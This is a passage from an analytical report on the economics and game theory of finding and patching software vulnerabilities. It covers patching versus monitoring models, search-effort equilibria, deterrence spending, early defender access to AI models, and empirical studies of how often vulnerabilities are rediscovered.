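With p = 0.5 and no further searching, the patching defender's sequence is 3.5, 2.6, 2.5, and then it stops falling. Repair capacity determines how quickly the defender fixes the vulnerabilities it has found, but the defender can't fix the ones it has missed.

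### New vulnerabilities in every round

Developers may add vulnerabilities while the defender is closing old ones. In the next table, p is 1 again, and a fixed number of new vulnerabilities appear before every round after the first. Both sides find them immediately.

| Game | New per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching three per round | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
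| Patching three per round | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Patching three per round | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| Monitoring three | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Monitoring three | 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| Monitoring three | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 35 |

If two new vulnerabilities arrive per round, the patching defender still clears the system, but needs eight rounds instead of four. If four arrive per round, it falls behind by one each round, even though it finds every vulnerability. The monitoring defender falls behind at any arrival rate because it never removes any.

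The patching defender would stay at seven if exactly three arrived per round, but not if arrivals and repairs happened at random times, as in the queue that Cosandal and colleagues study.

### Searching again in every round

When p is below 1, both sides can keep searching for what they missed. If each has a fresh chance p in every round, then after t rounds it has found any given vulnerability with probability

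1 − (1 − p)^t

More rounds therefore have the same effect as a better tool. With p = 0.1 and unlimited patching, the number of usable vulnerabilities rises and falls as rounds are added, just as it did when units of effort were added in the earlier case of diminishing returns.

A better tool moves both sides through this rise and fall more quickly. Adding up the usable vulnerabilities in every round gives a total of

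10(1 − p) / [p(2 − p)]

This is about 47 when p = 0.1, 14 when p = 0.3 and 7 when p = 0.5, and it falls whenever p rises. If a system stays in use until the defender has found everything, better discovery on both sides always helps the patching defender over the system's whole life, despite the attacker's early advantage.

The early advantage returns if users replace the system sooner. Over five rounds, the total rises from 5.8 at p = 0.05 to 11 at p = 0.2, then falls to 6.4 at p = 0.5. In this example, Garfinkel and Dafoe's offensive-then-defensive pattern still holds with extra rounds only if the system has a short life.

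New vulnerabilities don't reverse the long-run result as long as the defender can patch everything it finds. With two arriving per round, the average number of usable vulnerabilities settles at about 9.5 if p = 0.1 and 1.3 if p = 0.5.

Repeated searching does not help the monitoring defender in this way. If no new vulnerabilities arrive, both sides eventually know about all ten, whatever the value of p, and the attacker can use seven of them from then on. A better tool only gets the attacker to that point sooner.

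### Patches that fail or wear out

If each patch works with probability s, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities after one round of unlimited patching is

10p(1 − sp)

When 80% of patches work, this peaks at about 3.1 and falls to 2 at p = 1. When only half work, it never falls, rising from 3.75 at p = 0.5 to 5 at p = 1. When the defender has one attempt at each repair, better discovery eventually helps it only if more than half of its patches work.

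*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tests how well AI models attack and repair software, gives a reason to doubt that they will. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted changes to the code. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and a later test showed a successful attack. These results don't give a value for s, because a defender could fix the original vulnerability and still lose the round through another one.

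A patch may also work at first and stop working later. Majumdar and Chavan note that a defender can keep a test for an old flaw even after its system starts failing that test again. If the defender makes three patches per round and each lasts L rounds, it can keep 3L vulnerabilities closed at a time. When p = 1, patches that last one round leave seven of the ten vulnerabilities usable, exactly as in the monitoring game. Patches that last two rounds leave four usable, patches that last three rounds leave one, and patches that last four rounds are enough to keep all ten closed.

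Slow installation delays the benefit but doesn't remove it. Suppose users install patches gradually, as in the game Landolt and colleagues study, with half of them protected one round after a patch ships and the rest a round later. If a vulnerability that exposes half of the users counts as half a vulnerability, the sequence 7, 4, 1, 0 becomes 10, 8.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.

### A simulated computer network

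The example leaves out much of what happens on a real network, where an intruder moves between machines and defensive work interrupts ordinary work. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator that includes both. Its case study imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The defender can scan for unusual activity, clean or upgrade machines, restore an earlier state and block connections. Both sides learn by trial and error, and each repeatedly looks for a better response to the other's strategies until the two are close to an equilibrium.

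One experiment used ten devices over 30 steps. An exploit is a method of attacking a particular vulnerability. The attacker had one ordinary exploit and one zero-day exploit drawn at random from a set. Lanier and Vorobeychik varied the size of this set under two conditions.

In the first, the total number of zero-day flaws on the network stayed fixed. The attacker did worse as the number of types grew, because its one exploit was less likely to work on any particular device. If ten flaws were spread evenly over five types, a random exploit could attack two of them, but with 20 types it could attack only half a flaw on average.

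In the second, the number of flaws grew in proportion to the set. The attacker then compromised more devices and earned a higher payoff. The defender took more defensive actions but still did worse.

In a variation, the defender knew one of the possible zero-days. This always helped the defender, and it helped more when there were fewer possible zero-days, because the known one was then more likely to be the attacker's. Overlap helps the defender in the numerical example for a similar reason.

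These results support the idea that having more flaws favours the attacker. They don't show the effect of better discovery, because the attacker always had exactly one zero-day, however many were possible. The growing condition compares separate simulations with different numbers of flaws, so it doesn't show what happens when one system gains flaws over time.

Another result from the simulator is closer to the monitoring game. On larger networks, each scan covered a smaller share of the machines, and compromises became more frequent. The defender responded by scanning less often, because each scan achieved less for the same deduction from its payoff. The defender's payoff fell, but so did the attacker's, because the attacker took longer to find the most valuable machine. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs could not both have fallen.

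### How each assumption moves the result

| Change in assumption | Effect in the patching game | Effect in the monitoring game |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs fail or wear out | Helps the attacker; if every patch lasts one round, the game becomes a monitoring game | None, because the defender repairs nothing |
| The defender can handle more vulnerabilities per round | Helps the defender by clearing the backlog sooner | Helps the defender for as long as it keeps watching |
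| New vulnerabilities keep arriving | Helps the attacker; the backlog grows without limit if arrivals outpace repairs | Helps the attacker at any rate of arrival |
| The two sides' finds overlap more | Helps the defender; with identical finds, nothing is usable | Helps the defender, but gives the attacker more to gain from better discovery |
| The attacker can strike more vulnerabilities at once | Helps the attacker unless the defender has closed everything the attacker has found | Helps the attacker, which is certain to succeed with more than k attacks on different vulnerabilities |

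## What happens when players choose how hard to search

Most of the calculations so far assume that each side's search effort is constant. But searching costs money, and each side can stop when it no longer pays. A better tool may therefore change how much they search as well as how much they find.

### Cunningham's draft model

In Cunningham's draft, the attacker spends cA on searching and the defender spends cD. F(c) is the chance that a search costing c finds the vulnerability. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it wins with probability

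F(cA) − F(cD)

and otherwise it can't win.

This subtraction works only if both sides search in the same order. Suppose one of ten doors has a faulty lock. If the attacker tests the first nine doors and the defender tests the first six, the attacker gets in only if the faulty lock is on door 7, 8 or 9. The chance of that is 30%, or 90% minus 60%. If they tested the doors in unrelated orders, the chance would be 90% × 40%, or 36%.

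Cunningham claims that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies (plans that leave nothing to chance), but he marks his proof as needing a fix. The claim holds if each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, the first bit of searching is worth more than the effort it takes, and the defender loses as much from a break-in as the attacker gains.

If the attacker searches further than the defender, it stops where the gain from a little more effort just covers its cost. The defender has stopped earlier, where effort achieves more, so it would gain by continuing. If the attacker searches no further than the defender, it can't win, so it should save its money by not searching at all. The defender then has no reason to search either, but that gives the attacker a reason to start.

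At least one side must therefore choose at random, like the guard with two doors.

### Solving the model

Cunningham's post doesn't work through an example, so the one below is original to this report. Let F(c) = 1 − e^(−λc), where λ measures how productive searching is. The attacker gains V from a break-in, the defender loses V, and each unit of searching costs 1. The return on searching is highest at the start, at Vλ per unit, so nobody searches unless Vλ is above 1.

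Cunningham guesses that the defender always searches the same amount, while the attacker sometimes searches and sometimes stays out. The amounts follow from three conditions:

- When the attacker searches, it stops where more effort would return only what it costs. This means Vλe^(−λcA) = 1, so cA = ln(Vλ)/λ.
- The defender searches just enough for the attacker to break even, so V[F(cA) − F(cD)] = cA. The defender's chance of missing the vulnerability, e^(−λcD), is then (1 + ln Vλ)/(Vλ).
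- The attacker searches with the probability q that makes this amount the defender's best choice. This means qVλe^(−λcD) = 1, so q = 1/(1 + ln Vλ).

The attacker's overall chance of success is

q[F(cA) − F(cD)] = ln(Vλ) / [Vλ(1 + ln Vλ)]

Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The attacker breaks even whether it searches cA or stays out. If it searched no further than the defender, it would pay for the search and gain nothing, and any larger amount other than cA would lose money on average. If the defender searched less than cD, it would lose more from extra break-ins than it saved on searching. If it searched more, the extra searching would cost more than the losses it prevented.

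| Vλ | How often the attacker searches | Attacker's chance of finding the vulnerability when it searches | Defender's chance of finding it | Attacker's overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 85% | 17% | 1% | 13% |
| 1.9 | 61% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 38% | 80% | 48% | 12% |
| 10 | 30% | 90% | 67% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% | 80% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% | 94% | 0.8% |

Better tools on both sides raise λ, which corresponds to moving down the table. The attacker's chance of success rises to a peak of about 21% when Vλ is about 1.9, then falls towards zero as the defender finds most of what the attacker could find and the attacker increasingly stays out. This example therefore still shows offensive-then-defensive scaling when both sides choose their effort.

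The defender also saves money. If V is 10 and λ doubles from 1 to 2, the defender's spending on searching falls from 1.11 to 0.81 and its expected loss falls from 0.70 to 0.37. Doubling V instead has the same effect on the attacker's chance of success, cutting it from 7.0% to 3.7%, but the expected loss rises slightly, to 0.75, because each break-in costs twice as much.

### Independent finds and limited monitoring

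The need for randomness comes from the assumption that both sides search in the same order. If their finds are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability F(cA)[1 − F(cD)], and the game does have an equilibrium in pure strategies. When Vλ is above 2, the two sides' conditions for stopping are

Vλe^(−λcA)e^(−λcD) = 1 and Vλ(1 − e^(−λcA))e^(−λcD) = 1

Both conditions can hold only if e^(−λcA) is one half. The attacker therefore finds the vulnerability half the time, however good its tools are, and spends less on searching as the tools improve. The defender misses the vulnerability with probability 2/(Vλ), so the attacker succeeds with probability 1/(Vλ).

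If the defender can't patch, and its limited attention lets it stop only 30% of attacks on a vulnerability it has found, the attacker succeeds with probability F(cA)[1 − 0.3F(cD)]. The table compares the three cases, again with each side choosing its best level of effort.

| Vλ | Patching, same search order | Patching, independent finds | Monitoring, independent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19% | 33% | 33% |
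| 2 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 10% | 71% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 5% | 70% |

With monitoring, the defender doesn't find searching worthwhile until Vλ reaches about 4.3. The attacker's chance of success peaks there at 77% and then settles at 70%, because even a defender that finds every vulnerability stops only 30% of attacks. The difference between patching and monitoring therefore remains when players choose how hard to search. The fixed 30% is a simplification, though, since a defender that has found few vulnerabilities could monitor each one more closely.

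The result is different in a contest where the attacker wins with probability A/(A + D), with A and D standing for the attacker's and defender's effort. If the prize is worth V to each side and both face the same cost per unit of effort, each spends V/4 in equilibrium, whatever that cost is. Halving the cost doubles both sides' effort, and each still wins half the time.

### What it costs to deter an attacker

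In Majumdar and Chavan's Stackelberg game, where the defender invests first, both sides race to find a single vulnerability. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker breaks in and benefits until the defender repairs the system.

The attacker chooses an effort a and finds the vulnerability at rate ra, where r measures how productive its searching is. The defender finds it at rate m and ends a break-in at rate μ, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v per unit of time inside the system and pays c in advance for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is

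(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

and its best effort is

a = (1/r) × [√(vrm/(cμ)) − m]

or zero if the part in brackets is negative. The attacker therefore gives up when

mμ ≥ vr/c

(The printed theorem has a strict inequality, but its proof also allows equality.) The defender can reach this threshold by finding vulnerabilities faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both.

In the main example, v is 4 and the other quantities are all 1. The threshold is 4 but mμ is only 1, so the attacker chooses an effort of 1 and has a 50% chance of breaking in. To deter the attacker through discovery alone, the defender would have to raise m from 1 to 4.

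A stronger defence can make an attacker work harder before it gives up. In this example, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort from 0.75 to 1 but lowers its chance of breaking in from 75% to 50%. A company that sees attackers searching harder therefore can't conclude that its defences are getting worse.

If a better tool doubles both r and m, both sides of the threshold double, so the attacker still chooses an effort of 1, and the chance of a break-in stays at 50%. If the repair rate doubles too, the chance falls to 29%. Equal improvement in discovery doesn't help the defender here because the defender has to find the vulnerability before the attacker does, whereas in Cunningham's model it helps because the defender only has to find the vulnerability as well.

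### When to pay for discovery, repair or both

Majumdar and Chavan's defender chooses m and μ to minimise its spending plus its expected loss. Raising the discovery rate by one unit costs κ, and raising the repair rate by one unit costs η. In the table, both rates start at 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while the attacker is inside. The values of κ and η are chosen here to show each kind of result.

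| Price of discovery, κ | Price of repair, η | What the defender buys | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2 | Repair | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Both, enough to deter | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0% | 2.3 |

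In this example, the defender chooses no protection if κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. It chooses full deterrence if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. Between these limits, it chooses some protection but leaves the attacker a reason to search.

Deterrence is always possible if the defender spends enough, but it can cost more than the harm it prevents. Write θ for the threshold vr/c, and m₀ and μ₀ for the rates the defender starts with. When the cheapest way to deter an attack involves buying both discovery and repair, it costs

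2√(κηθ) − κm₀ − ημ₀

With κ at 1.5 and η at 2, this is 3.4. The defender does better by investing 1.4 and accepting an expected loss of 1.6.

The cost of attacking also affects what the defender should buy. In another experiment, κ is 0.6 and η is 1.2. When a unit of the attacker's effort costs only 0.125, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender puts all its spending into repair and raises the repair rate to 2.4. This cuts the average time the attacker spends inside to 0.30, from 0.79 when the defender can buy only discovery, and cuts the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Once the attacker's effort costs 0.6 per unit, the defender spends on deterrence. At 4 or more per unit, the attacker stays away even if the defender buys nothing.

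A tool that makes attacks easy could therefore make it sensible for defenders to concentrate on ending break-ins quickly. However, the numbers are illustrative, and the investment won't deter attackers unless they believe the company repairs break-ins quickly, which it may find hard to convince a stranger of.

### Who searches when inspection is difficult

A defender can also make searching harder by hiding how its system works. Security researchers call this "security by obscurity" and have long argued against it. One of their reasons is that secrecy may discourage the people who would report a vulnerability more than those who would exploit it. Park and Park (2026) model this effect in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

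In the simplest game, two hackers each choose between an open system, which anyone can inspect for free, and a closed system, which costs k to inspect. If both choose the same system, the first to find a vulnerability wins, and each hacker's chance of winning depends on skill. Good hackers report what they find, and bad hackers exploit it. Bad hackers gain more from winning because selling or exploiting a vulnerability usually pays much better than reporting it.

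Suppose hackers are equally skilled and each has a 20% chance of being bad. Winning is worth 20 to a bad hacker and 10 to a good one, and inspecting the closed system costs 4. In equilibrium, bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers choose the open one. A hacker wins 90% of the time on the closed system, where they are less likely to face a rival, and 60% of the time on the open one. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 6 to a bad hacker, more than the cost of 4, but only 3 to a good hacker.

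Only bad hackers search the closed system. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the two hackers is bad and so finds a vulnerability there. On the open system, only good hackers find vulnerabilities.

If inspecting the closed system costs 12, neither kind of hacker tries, so obscurity protects it completely. Both kinds search the open system, where a bad hacker wins 20% of the time. Park and Park prove that when someone finds a vulnerability, the finder is more likely to be bad if the system is closed than if it is open, as long as the value to a bad hacker is at least 2k. The example with a cost of 12 does not meet this condition.

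Better search tools might have the same effect as lowering k. In the example, lowering k from 12 to 4 raises the chance that a bad hacker wins the closed system from zero to 36%. If k falls to 1, a quarter of good hackers start searching the closed system too, and the chance drops slightly to 32%. A company that relies on secrecy could become much less safe when inspection gets easier, and the good hackers who join the search may not offset the added risk.

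Park and Park extend the result to many hackers and many systems, with hackers who differ in how much they value a find. A closed system could still be safer overall if nobody searched it, so the result requires enough hackers to make this unlikely. If an average of five hackers out of a large population search a system, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7%. When there are enough hackers, and bad hackers are sufficiently overrepresented among those who value a find most, a good hacker is more likely to win on each open system than on each closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to.

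The proof for large numbers of hackers assumes that at least some good hackers can search open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a small amount, the result may fail when there are very many hackers, although Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. They also assume that good and bad hackers are equally skilled, and they don't model what happens after someone finds a vulnerability. For example, if the owner takes months to fix a reported vulnerability, a bad hacker who finds it second can still exploit it.

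### Releasing a better search tool

The makers of a search tool can influence both sides by choosing who gets it first. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, a laboratory chooses whether to give the defender early access to a new AI model, and for how many weeks. It can also withhold the model from both sides.

The attacker has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. Each week, each player can attempt one step on one vulnerability, with a chance of success that depends on the player's AI model. Each player can see the other's progress.

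Once an exploit is ready, the attacker can use it every week. Each use lowers the defender's welfare by the share of users without the patch. After the patch ships, this share falls by 11 percentage points a week, so protecting everyone takes about nine weeks. The attacker and defender play a zero-sum game that lasts 48 weeks. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week it keeps the model from the attacker.

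The times below are for a single vulnerability and add up the average wait for each step, using the success rates in the paper. They leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

| AI model on both sides | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
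| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's trouble to its longer list of steps. But on these averages, with the two oldest models, the defender ships its patch before the exploit is ready despite having more to do. It falls behind with newer models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises much faster than the chances of writing and testing a patch. The nine weeks of installation also don't get shorter as the models improve.

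In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.8 to −13.2. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.5 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. By the table's figures, the defender ships after about 10 weeks, while the attacker needs about 12 to prepare an exploit.

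For this pair of models, the laboratory's best choice is to give the defender a head start of 24 weeks when there are two vulnerabilities, or 12 weeks when there is one. These figures assume a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay, and a higher penalty shortens the best head start.

The success rates are also estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the rates from benchmark results and other published evidence. When they varied the rates to reflect disagreements among these experts, early access for the defender remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But the real uncertainty could be larger, because one model played all five roles and its estimates may share the same errors.

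The rates of writing and testing patches had the most influence on the defender's welfare and the success of attacks. A tool that speeds up this work could therefore help the defender more than one that only finds vulnerabilities faster.

Early access also requires the laboratory to tell defenders from attackers and to stop the model from leaking. Some organisations are both.

### Disclosing a vulnerability or keeping it

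An intelligence agency may find a vulnerability in software that its own government uses. It can disclose the vulnerability so that everyone can patch it, or keep it secret to use in attacks and leave its own side exposed. The US National Security Agency has said it discloses 91% of the zero-days it finds. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out in *How Shall We Play a Game?* that the agency didn't mention whether it had exploited any of these before or after disclosing them.

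The game has two players who use the same vulnerable software, such as two countries. In each round, a player who knows about the vulnerability can attack, publish a patch, or keep the vulnerability for later. Neither player knows for certain whether the other has found it.

Attacking and patching both reveal information to the other player. The victim of an attack may detect it and reuse the exploit against the attacker, which the paper calls a ricochet. A published patch lets the other player build an exploit after some delay.

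An earlier model by Moore and colleagues gave each player a single choice between attacking and disclosing, and concluded that the first player to find a vulnerability should always attack. Bao and colleagues show that this can be wrong when the game continues, because the attacker then has to consider what happens next.

In one example, the first player gains 1 per round from attacking, while the second gains 20. If the first player attacks, there is a 90% chance that the second detects the exploit and can use it from the next round. The first player therefore risks losing 20 per round for a gain of 1. Its best plan is to publish a patch and then attack two rounds later, when it has protected its own machines but the slower second player hasn't finished patching.

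In another example, both players do best to publish a patch as soon as they find the vulnerability, and neither ever attacks. But if neither player can reuse the other's exploits, both attack as soon as they can. If they can reuse exploits but the second player patches more slowly, the first player attacks the machines that remain exposed.

Better discovery should make a secret vulnerability less valuable, though Bao and colleagues don't test how it would change these choices. If a rival has a 1% chance per round of finding the vulnerability, it has a 90% chance of still being secret after ten rounds. If the rival's chance is 50%, the rival will almost certainly have found it by then. The owner then has less reason to wait, but whether to attack or disclose still depends on the risk of a ricochet and on how fast each side can patch.

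The paper also applies the model to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems attacked one another's programs and patched their own. The third-placed team, Shellphish, attacked and patched as soon as it could. Replaying the contest with the model's choices raised its score from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have been enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money.

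Part of the improvement came from withdrawing patches. A patch could lower a team's score by making its program less available, so leaving a vulnerability open was sometimes better. But the replay kept the other teams' actions fixed. If those teams had seen that Shellphish was leaving some vulnerabilities open, they might have attacked those programs more.

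## How many vulnerabilities there are and whether both sides find the same ones

Patching a vulnerability helps a defender only if an attacker has already found it or would have found it later. It helps more if few other vulnerabilities remain for the attacker to use instead. Since 2004, researchers have tried to measure how often both sides find the same vulnerabilities and how many remain, mostly by studying vulnerability reports for widely used software. They disagree about how much defensive searching achieves.

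### Why overlap matters

Suppose each side finds five of ten vulnerabilities and the defender patches its five.

| How the two searches relate | Vulnerabilities both sides find | Vulnerabilities the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds only what the defender misses | 0 | 5 |
| The finds are independent, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume | 2.5 on average | 2.5 on average |
| Both sides find the same five | 5 | 0 |

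Chauvin describes attackers who aim for the situation in the top row. Defenders often use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. The OSS-Fuzz service reports which parts of open-source programs its fuzzing reaches, so attackers can concentrate on the rest. But if both sides review the same code with the same AI model, he thinks they would probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, though this is his intuition and not a test result.

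Overlap matters even more when there are many vulnerabilities. If each side independently finds 50 of 1,000, they have 2.5 in common on average, so the attacker can still use an average of 47.5. If both sides find the same 50, the attacker can use none of them.

### The case against defensive searching

Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, makes the best-known argument that defenders gain little from finding vulnerabilities. He imagines a researcher who is the first to find a vulnerability in a popular program. If she reports it, the resulting patch alerts attackers, who break into computers that don't have the patch yet. Here, the public cost means the damage from these break-ins.

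If she keeps quiet and no attacker ever finds the vulnerability, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, he uses it secretly for a while, which adds a private cost. Eventually somebody notices, the company publishes a patch, and the public cost follows anyway. Let p be the chance that an attacker finds it. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

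If the private cost is $20 million and the public cost is $100 million, p must be above 83%, and it must still be above 50% if the two costs are equal. This calculation changes if the company can fix the flaw without revealing it, for example in a routine update that attackers don't examine closely.

Rescorla couldn't observe attackers rediscovering vulnerabilities, so he used the rate at which people report new ones. He assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order. If they find 100 of a program's 1,000 vulnerabilities during its lifetime, each has a 10% chance of being found, so p is at most 10%. If the reporting rate stays constant over the years, people have found only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities, so p must be small.

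He tested this with ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For four operating systems, he checked whether the number of vulnerabilities reported each quarter fell after release. Windows NT 4.0 had 111 vulnerabilities in total, Solaris 2.5.1 had 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 had 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 had 39. His regressions showed no significant decline for any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

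When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, the number found did fall with age. The fitted curve implies that half are found within about 2.8 years, though the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. He thought even this decline was exaggerated, because his data covered only 1997 to 2002, and a vulnerability in a program released in 2000 could not reach five years of age in that period.

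He added that reporting may not be worthwhile even if attackers eventually find everything, because it brings forward harm that would otherwise come later. If people discount future costs by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if the private cost is more than about 12% of the public cost. At 12% a year, the private cost must be more than about half the public cost.

The weakest part of this case is the inference from "no significant decline" to "little or no decline". Rescorla's best estimate for FreeBSD was that the rate of discovery halved about every two years, but the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate, so the data were consistent with both a fairly quick decline and none. ICAT also often omitted older versions that contained a vulnerability, which made the vulnerability's age uncertain. Rescorla discusses these problems and says the poor data allow only limited confidence.

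The assumption that vulnerabilities are found in random order matters just as much. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

### Do the vulnerabilities in old code run out?

Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, because if even its vulnerabilities showed no decline, other systems would presumably do no better. They traced each vulnerability through the source code's change history, which let them date when it entered the code far more reliably than was possible with ICAT.

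People reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the first version the study covers. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. (These printed counts add up to 86, not 87.) The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

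The decline was slow. Half of the 87 vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models, and one performed acceptably. According to that model, people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the study, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. The expected time between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42 days.

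But they didn't know how many people were searching or how hard. If people lost interest in searching OpenBSD, reports would have fallen even with many vulnerabilities left to find. The researchers also counted some groups of related flaws as one vulnerability, which may have made the decline look faster.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for signs that vulnerabilities were being depleted in three software projects, which should make fixes rarer. For Mozilla and for Tomcat, a program that runs web applications, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that less effort was going into them, or that fewer people were needed because fewer vulnerabilities were turning up.

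Estimates of how many vulnerabilities remain have also been far too low. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) fitted two models to the 39 vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD 2.2 by May 2000. One model estimated that about four remained, and the other about eleven. The later study starts one version later, and its data include about 60 more vulnerabilities found in the old code between mid-2000 and November 2005. The two studies count vulnerabilities slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Ozment now directs readers to the later results, which show a slower decline.

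In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. Half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before a patch, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. For Firefox, the figures were 308 days and a little over four years.

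These long lifetimes are also a reason to be cautious about the decline. If a tenth of OpenBSD's known vulnerabilities went unpatched for seven years, a release from 2018 will seem in 2020 to have fewer vulnerabilities than it does, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The lifetimes also depend on how vulnerabilities are dated, because a patch may change several lines of code that different releases introduced. Shi and colleagues used the newest of these lines for the figures above. Using the oldest raises the lifetimes of 306 Firefox vulnerabilities from less than a year to more than a year.

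### How often do two people find the same vulnerability?

The decline in OpenBSD shows that searching can deplete the vulnerabilities in old code, but it doesn't show that defenders find the ones attackers would have used. Ozment looked for direct evidence of rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. He counted a rediscovery only if at least one of two finders, or at least two of three, confirmed in a public report or by email that they had worked independently. Of the 182 vulnerabilities, 14 (7.7%) met this test, including two that three people had found.

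The true figure was probably higher. A second finder could receive credit only between the first report and the patch, a period that usually lasted less than three months. Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report, and attackers don't report what they find. However, Microsoft may sometimes have treated two similar flaws as one, which would make the figure too high.

Two 2017 studies of larger collections reached different rates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation checked which of the vulnerabilities behind more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection had become public. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities a year, and that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among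 more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that someone else found 15% to 20% of these within a year.

| Study | What counts as a rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Someone else reports it to Microsoft before the patch | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | Someone makes public a vulnerability from a private collection | 5.7% a year |
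| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Someone else reports the same vulnerability to the developers | 15% to 20% a year |

Part of the difference comes from the length of time measured. If Microsoft took three months to release a typical patch and rediscovery continued at a steady rate, 7.7% would become about 27% over a year. If it took six months, the annual figure would be about 15%.

The studies also sample different vulnerabilities. People who sell or use zero-days have reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, while a public bug tracker receives many that are easy to spot. Each study misses some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could not tell when a second group had found the same vulnerability and kept it secret, and they had only one collection, which may not resemble others. Herr, Schneier and Morris relied on developers to recognise and record duplicates, and their data included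 only finders who chose to report.

These differences compound over five years, so someone else finds about 25% of vulnerabilities at a rate of 5.7% a year and 67% at 20% a year. For reporting to be worthwhile under the formula, the private cost must be about three times the public cost at the lower rate, but only about half the public cost at the higher rate. Both calculations assume that every rediscoverer is an attacker, as Rescorla did to make the case for reporting as strong as possible.

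### Why frequent rediscovery need not mean a small stock

People may often find the same vulnerabilities because some are much easier to find than others. Ozment lists several reasons: searchers use similar tools, they concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and when someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for the same kind elsewhere. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that process images.

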